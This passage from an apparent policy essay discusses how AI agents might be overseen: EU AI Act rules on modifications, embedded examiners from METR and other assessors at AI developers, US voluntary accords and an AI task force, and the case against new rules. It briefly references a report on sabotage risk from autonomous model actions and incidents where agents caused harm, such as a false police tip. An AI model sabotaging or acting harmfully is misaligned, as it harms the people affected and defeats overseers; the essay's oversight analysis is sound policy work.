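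No regulator currently approves purchasing agents, so a customer would have to negotiate a plan by contract. The EU AI Act's rules on changes specified in advance come closest to a general system of this kind, but they cover only high-risk uses and do not yet apply. Other significant changes ("substantial modifications" in the act) will need a new assessment. Suppliers will also have to monitor a high-risk system throughout its life, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant, and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

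A customer can become responsible for those duties by giving a general agent a new task. If a European clinic told the agent that buys its gloves to rank job applicants, the system would become high-risk, and the law could treat the clinic as its supplier. This is a sensible way to stop firms evading the rules, but the manager who typed the instruction might not know that it made the clinic responsible.

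The act regulates the underlying models separately, and the test for changes to those models works poorly for agents. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model usually counts as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Computing power is a reasonable measure of how much a model has changed, but giving an agent a payment card requires no training and may change the risk far more than modifying the model would.

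### Resident examiners

Bank supervisors have long placed examiners inside the largest banks, and some AI companies now have a private version. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from autonomous actions by Anthropic's models as very low but not negligible. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to employees' access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The next month OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

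In the earlier cases, overseers often had to rely on incomplete information from the organizations they oversaw. Access of this kind addresses that weakness. The Ombudsman relied on what Australian departments told him about Robodebt, and the FAA received information about MCAS in fragments. An examiner who works inside a company can ask to see the original records and notice what the official summary leaves out. Such an examiner should be able to check, for example, California's allegation about the gap between 80 incidents and 27.

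A bank examiner also has legal authority, so a bank cannot tell its examiner to leave. AI companies chose their examiners and wrote the terms, so an examiner who becomes too critical may fear losing access. Publishing the terms helps, because outsiders would notice if a company ended an arrangement abruptly.

Examiners at a few developers would also miss most of what happens after a customer connects a model to a payment card. Examiners at Anthropic might learn something valuable, such as that a model tends to repeat failed actions, but they would not see the clinics' email settings. Even a much larger METR could not place staff in every business that uses an agent.

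Government examiners could have stronger powers, but they need independence from politicians as well as from companies. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at CAISSI, the US government's centre for AI safety and an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A White House that wanted good news about AI could pressure them, as Boeing's managers pressured the employees who acted for the FAA.

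### Voluntary promises in Washington

The United States has no general federal statute on AI agents. An executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, but explicitly ruled out treating this as a licence (The Washington Times, 2026). In September six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

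After the visa applications came to light, the president's new AI task force told companies to report and correct such behaviour immediately. It is also building a system for them to report breaches and other problems. But it did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting in October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force ordered a report on the risks and has 120 days to decide how the government should handle the technology.

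Reporting is a good place to begin because officials can't fix a problem they don't know about. But companies decide what to report, and they have an obvious reason to leave out embarrassing cases. California already requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days, but the definition focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. It probably doesn't cover a false police tip, and it certainly doesn't cover the gloves.

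Congress has considered firmer duties. In June a House member from each party released a draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the consultancy EY, it would require the leading developers to undergo outside audits, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Like the resident examiners, these measures concern the companies that build the models more than the businesses that use them.

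### The case against new rules

The Trump administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, and the vice president praised that preference when the September accord was announced (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A respectable legal argument for waiting is that a special law for agents might add little and cause disputes about what counts as an agent. Contract law already covers the glove orders, Air Canada lost under ordinary negligence law, and California found two old statutes to use against OpenAI.

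The SEC ran into that difficulty in 2023, when it proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in firms that use predictive software to deal with investors. According to *Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024), more than a dozen members of Congress complained that the rule's definition was broad enough to cover spreadsheets. Three legal scholars thought that existing law, if stretched, might cover much of what the SEC wanted. The commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

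Early rules may also rest on the wrong picture of the technology. A legislature that acted in 2023 would probably have regulated chatbots' output. One that acts now might require a person to approve every action an agent takes, which is practical for an agent that makes three purchases a week but not for a team of 700 agents. Such rules can stay in force long after the technology has changed, as Section 230 has.

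Markets may also solve part of the problem. Frazier describes the economist Tyler Cowen's argument that competition will produce many different trading models, which are less likely to all react the same way in a panic. The evidence so far is not encouraging, however. Wang and Saxena cite research in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones, because they tended to make the same errors.

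The argument from existing law is strongest on who pays for harm, and weaker on finding out what happened and stopping it in time. Robodebt lasted more than four years even though it was illegal from the start. Bonta could sue OpenAI partly because the company had disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and he might have had nothing to investigate if the developer had been less open.

The risk of writing wrong assumptions into law also varies from rule to rule. Requiring every business agent that can spend money to have a spending limit it cannot change assumes very little about how the agent works. The requirement would have made sense for Knight's software in 2012 and should still make sense if something else replaces language models. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to extend it to household agents, such as one that orders groceries, and a firm could still set its limit too high to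 be useful. A rule that listed approved models or prescribed the wording of prompts would probably be out of date before it took effect.
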